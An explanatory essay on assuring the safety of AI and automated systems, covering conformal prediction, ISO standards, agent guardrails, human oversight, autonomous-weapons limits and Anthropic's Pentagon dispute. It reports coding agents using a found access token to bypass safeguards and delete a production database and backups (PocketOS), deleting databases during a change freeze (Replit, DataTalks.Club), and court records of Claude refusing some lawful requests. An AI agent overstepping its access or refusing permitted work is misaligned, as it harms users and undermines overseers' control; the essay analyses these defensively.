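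*Conformal prediction* gives a stronger mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of including the right one. For the level crossing, engineers could take 99 correctly labelled pictures and record the probability the network gave to the correct label each time. They would find the cutoff that 90 of the 99 values reach, say 0.2. For each new picture, the system reports every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives 0.55 to "clear", 0.35 to "vehicle" and 0.10 to "animal", the set contains "clear" and "vehicle", so the train slows down.

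The set includes the correct label 90% of the time if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked, and it reaches the cutoff if it lands in the top 90. This holds even if the network is poor, though a poor network produces larger and less useful sets.

The guarantee holds only on average, though. If a tenth of pictures are foggy, the sets could include the right label 95% of the time in clear weather and only 45% in fog, and the average would still be 90%. An attacker, or a change in the cameras or the weather, can invalidate the guarantee. A very low error rate also requires a lot of data. To miss the correct label at most once in a million pictures without listing every label each time, engineers would need about a million labelled pictures.

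Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford applied the method to language models in 2024 by deleting the least certain claims from each answer. They could guarantee that 80% to 90% of the answers were correct while keeping most of the text. That level of reliability would be useful in a research assistant but is far too low for a railway signal.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with unforeseen hazards in road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups.

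| Scenario | What developers do about it |
|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Confirm that the vehicle handles it |
| Known, hazardous | Change the design or restrict where the vehicle can drive |
| Unknown, hazardous | Search for it with varied tests, road driving and monitoring after release |
| Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing in particular, though tests will reveal some |

A car pulling over with a person trapped underneath was probably an unknown hazardous scenario for Cruise until the October 2023 collision. The software change that followed was meant to make the scenario harmless.

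Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They can estimate how often new hazards turn up. If three million kilometres of representative driving reveal no new hazardous scenarios, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that new ones appear less than once per million kilometres on average. The estimate requires somebody to recognise hazardous scenarios even when they don't end in a crash.

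ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, safety requirements for AI components and monitoring after release. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it is provisional and valid for three years at first and six at most, after which ISO must replace or withdraw it.

Other industries can consult ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under an AI's control. Runtime assurance with a simple backup is an example of the third. ISO and IEC, the electrotechnical standards body, are now developing a more formal successor, TS 22440, in separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.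 ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A company that wants to put AI in a safety function therefore has more advice than agreed requirements to work from.

### Agents with no simple backup

A general-purpose AI agent might rewrite a program one day and reorganise a customer database the next. No simple backup can finish such work, because only another complex agent could do it. Stopping the agent is not always safe either, since a half-moved database could be unusable. Designers therefore limit what the agent can do, how fast it can act, and how much it can change irreversibly.

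An incident in late April 2026 shows what happens when these limits are missing. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by itself, found an access token (a kind of password for programs), and used the token to delete the storage that held the company's live database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

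In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. Railway hosted the database, and users who deleted storage through its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead sent a command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately. The agent's token also gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its website did not make clear which one to choose.

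Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. It also began delaying the deletion of backups, which had seemed to disappear along with the database. Another customer had already reported losing data through the same command on 13 April, in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. An employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. The delay protects equally well against a tired engineer's mistakes, so adding it didn't require predicting that an agent would misread its task.

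Either a narrower token or a delayed deletion would have prevented most of the damage. A rate limit would not have, because one command was enough to cause it. Rate and spending limits are better suited to harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent can approve refunds of up to £50, and no more than 20 an hour, it can lose the company at most £1,000 an hour. A hundred copies of the agent could lose £100,000 an hour, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds across all copies.

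An automatic stop can prevent a mistake from growing. For example, a system could suspend an agent that tries to use a credential nobody gave it. That might have stopped the PocketOS agent, whereas a person reading its log would have had about nine seconds to intervene. To make stopping safer, designers can have the agent work on a copy and replace the original only when the work is complete.

Such limits need to be enforced at the system they protect. Prisma's database tools refuse to run their most destructive commands for agents they detect until a person consents, but an agent with the right password could bypass the tools, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's website. Instructing an agent not to act is an even weaker safeguard. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze evidently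 had not removed the agent's ability to make changes. After a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, the site's founder left the agent as it was. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he added backups, daily restore tests, and protection against deletion.

These measures also depend on designers recognising which actions are dangerous. A delay on deletions doesn't help if an agent overwrites every customer's address with a blank, because the system doesn't treat that as a deletion. Older copies of the data would help if somebody noticed the error before the system discarded them. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read, so the only protection is to check them before the agent acts.

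## People as the safeguard, and limits on the damage

Designers often have a person check irreversible actions before they are carried out. A person can draw on knowledge that isn't built into the system, and so may respond sensibly to a situation its designers never considered. To do so, the person must be paying attention, understand what is happening and have time to act.

How much time people have to intervene depends partly on whether they are *in the loop* and approve each action, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or *on the loop* and can only stop the system. Scharre uses *out of the loop* for systems that nobody can correct until the task is over, such as a thermostat in an empty house. These labels can make control sound stronger than it is. Someone who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car is on the loop, but may have no time to prevent a crash in fast, dense traffic.

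### Petrov's false alarm

The best case for keeping a person in the loop is what happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report any attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and the new computer system was probably wrong, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

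Petrov could doubt the warning without knowing about the reflections, because he knew that a country starting a nuclear war would try to destroy the other side's missiles, which would take far more than five of its own. Programmers could have written a rule that treated warnings of very small attacks as doubtful, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

The incident is strong evidence that a person can catch a failure the designers missed, but it does little to establish how often people will. Another officer might have followed the procedure, and Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov was also lucky that the false alarm was implausible. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, the same reasoning would have given him grounds to believe them.

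### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to relying on people in this way. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. In an automated chemical plant, for example, the operator may have little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to take over at the most difficult moment.

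By then the operator may be out of practice. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become unskilled again. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots and has to correct. The operator may also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. In plants with manual control, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

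Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Lost practice can cancel out most of the benefit of better automation. Suppose an operator works 200 shifts a year and the automation fails once in 50 shifts. The operator deals with four failures a year and handles 95% of them correctly, so one goes wrong about every five years. Engineers then make the automation ten times more reliable. The operator now meets a failure once every two and a half years, and if lack of practice cuts the success rate to 60%, one still goes wrong about every six years.

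The loss of Air France flight 447 fits Bainbridge's argument. On 1 June 2009, the airliner's speed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. Within 11 seconds the pilots had identified that the speed readings had failed, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they then made a series of mistakes that caused it to stall, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and to automation that was hard to understand.

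Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to fix. This is a drawback of graceful degradation. She thought that only an automatic response could handle a failure that develops within seconds. If people could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

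### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to a radar operator's. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

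People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more about it.

But these rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested program, so a high rate of switching does not necessarily show bias.

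*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and counted wrong advice separately. It compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had also attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

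This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. The cadets paid more attention than the public did to what the researchers told them about how well the adviser had been tested, which is what good training should achieve.

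Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups. This probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each would have had about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

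The cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes and had to make a decision in every round. The experiment therefore did not test whether people stay alert when nothing happens for hours, or whether they notice a danger that the machine misses. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which suggests that people may be least prepared for failures of the most reliable machines.

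### Boredom in a Patriot crew

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the reply, thinks nobody can reliably stay alert that long, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

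Training can still change how a crew responds to an alert. The Army began teaching operators that the system could be wrong and how to query it for evidence that supported or contradicted its identification of an aircraft. The Army also added exercises based on the 2003 incidents and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But by 2017, according to Hawley, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

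Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases, so that they learn from experience when to trust the system. He warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. For about 20 years, American air defence systems had to be under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley found that officials could consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

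### When a person makes things worse

People can also override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner although the ship's combat system had correct data about it.

Even a useful human check can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose an air defence system proposes 1,000 launches, of which 10 are at friendly aircraft. An operator stops five of those 10 but also stops 20 of the 990 launches at real threats. Mistakes rise from 10 to 25. The check is still worth having if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than four times as bad as letting a threat through.

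Delay can matter more than mistakes. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each launch, the battery can fire at only six of them. Hawley supports a high level of automation against such saturation attacks. He warns that an operator who trusts the system too little can also be dangerous.

Scharre hopes to combine the strengths of people and machines, as in chess games where a person and a computer play as a team. When he wrote in 2016, such teams could beat a computer playing alone. But he acknowledged that with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected that as computers improved, people would need more time per move to contribute anything.

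### Damage potential

People will sometimes notice a failure too late, so designers can also limit what the system can do in the meantime. Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing system could do before somebody can correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on the kind of target, the power of each shot, its rate of fire, ammunition and range, and how long it takes somebody to intervene. Because identical weapons can all fail in the same way, he recommends adding up the damage potential of all those in use at once.

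Scharre compares four weapons for destroying enemy radars. He supposes that all four have the same targeting fault, which makes them attack friendly or civilian objects.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time to find a wrong target | Possible wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | At most about 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy, which circles over an area and dives into a radar | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One per launch |
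| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, before each strike | The missile's short flight | One per approved strike |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM and a Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. After a mistake, the operator can stop launching either weapon but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. The fully autonomous drone is the most dangerous of the three because it can repeat a mistake.

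Suppose such a drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes. A fault makes it attack friendly radars, and every shot hits. If an operator stops it five minutes after the first launch, it has already fired three missiles, at zero, two and four minutes. The table also gives the total for 20 drones that develop the same fault together, and the effect of loading only two missiles on each.

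| Delay before somebody stops the drones | One drone, 8 missiles | 20 drones, 8 missiles each | 20 drones, 2 missiles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 160 | 40 |

The last column stops at 40 whether the cause is a programming mistake, an enemy hacker or something nobody has thought of. As with a runtime monitor, designers don't need to predict the cause.

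Stock exchanges use a similar protection. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. A government report blamed an unusually fast automated sale, but prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with measures including "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the cause. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no regulator who can halt both sides, so each military has to build in its own limits.

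A limit on damage has to be independent of the part that fails. A drone with two missiles cannot fire a third even if an enemy takes control of it, but the enemy might be able to change a boundary stored in its software. Limiting ammunition also doesn't prevent the first shot. Scharre worries that autonomous drones patrolling during a crisis could start a war with a single attack that no commander intended.

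These limits make weapons less useful, and commanders have to weigh that definite loss against a failure that may never happen. A drone with two missiles can destroy at most two radars, so an air force would need four times as many flights to deliver the same number of missiles. A weapon with a short flight time may miss a radar that the enemy turns on later. A drone that needs permission to attack is useless for attack if the enemy jams its radio link.

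### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires thorough checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and suitable training and procedures. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator, which limits the damage it can do.

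The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The Arms Control Association notes that it leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Without a definition, one policy can cover both a slow drone and a defence against incoming missiles, but violations are hard to identify. Hawley's experience with "positive human control" suggests such a phrase may have little effect on how crews work.

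The policy may soon change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, mentions a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop, and says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

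Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planning is under way.

There has been less progress on international rules. Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, an expert group adopted a final report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In an earlier draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, the group asked states to take measures against automation bias.

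Before the treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate bans on some autonomous weapons and controls on others in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). It warned of unlawful killings and of nobody being held responsible for them. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

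The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says leading developers of such weapons, including Russia and the United States, want more freedom to develop them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic tried to set its own limits through contracts that prohibited the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to remove either restriction. In February 2026, he and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk.

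According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. Court records described Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

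Both sides have a reasonable safety argument. A model that chooses the wrong target could kill the wrong people, and a fleet running that model could repeat the mistake. But a model that unexpectedly refuses to help during an attack has also failed, and people could die as a result. Commanders can plan around a restriction written into a contract much more easily than around refusals they cannot predict.

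Two courts have reached different results, under different laws, on the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled one version of the label unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, whatever its motives. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

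Neither case depended on whether Claude could select targets safely. It would be hard to show by testing that it could, because the model keeps changing and an enemy would look for situations the tests left out.
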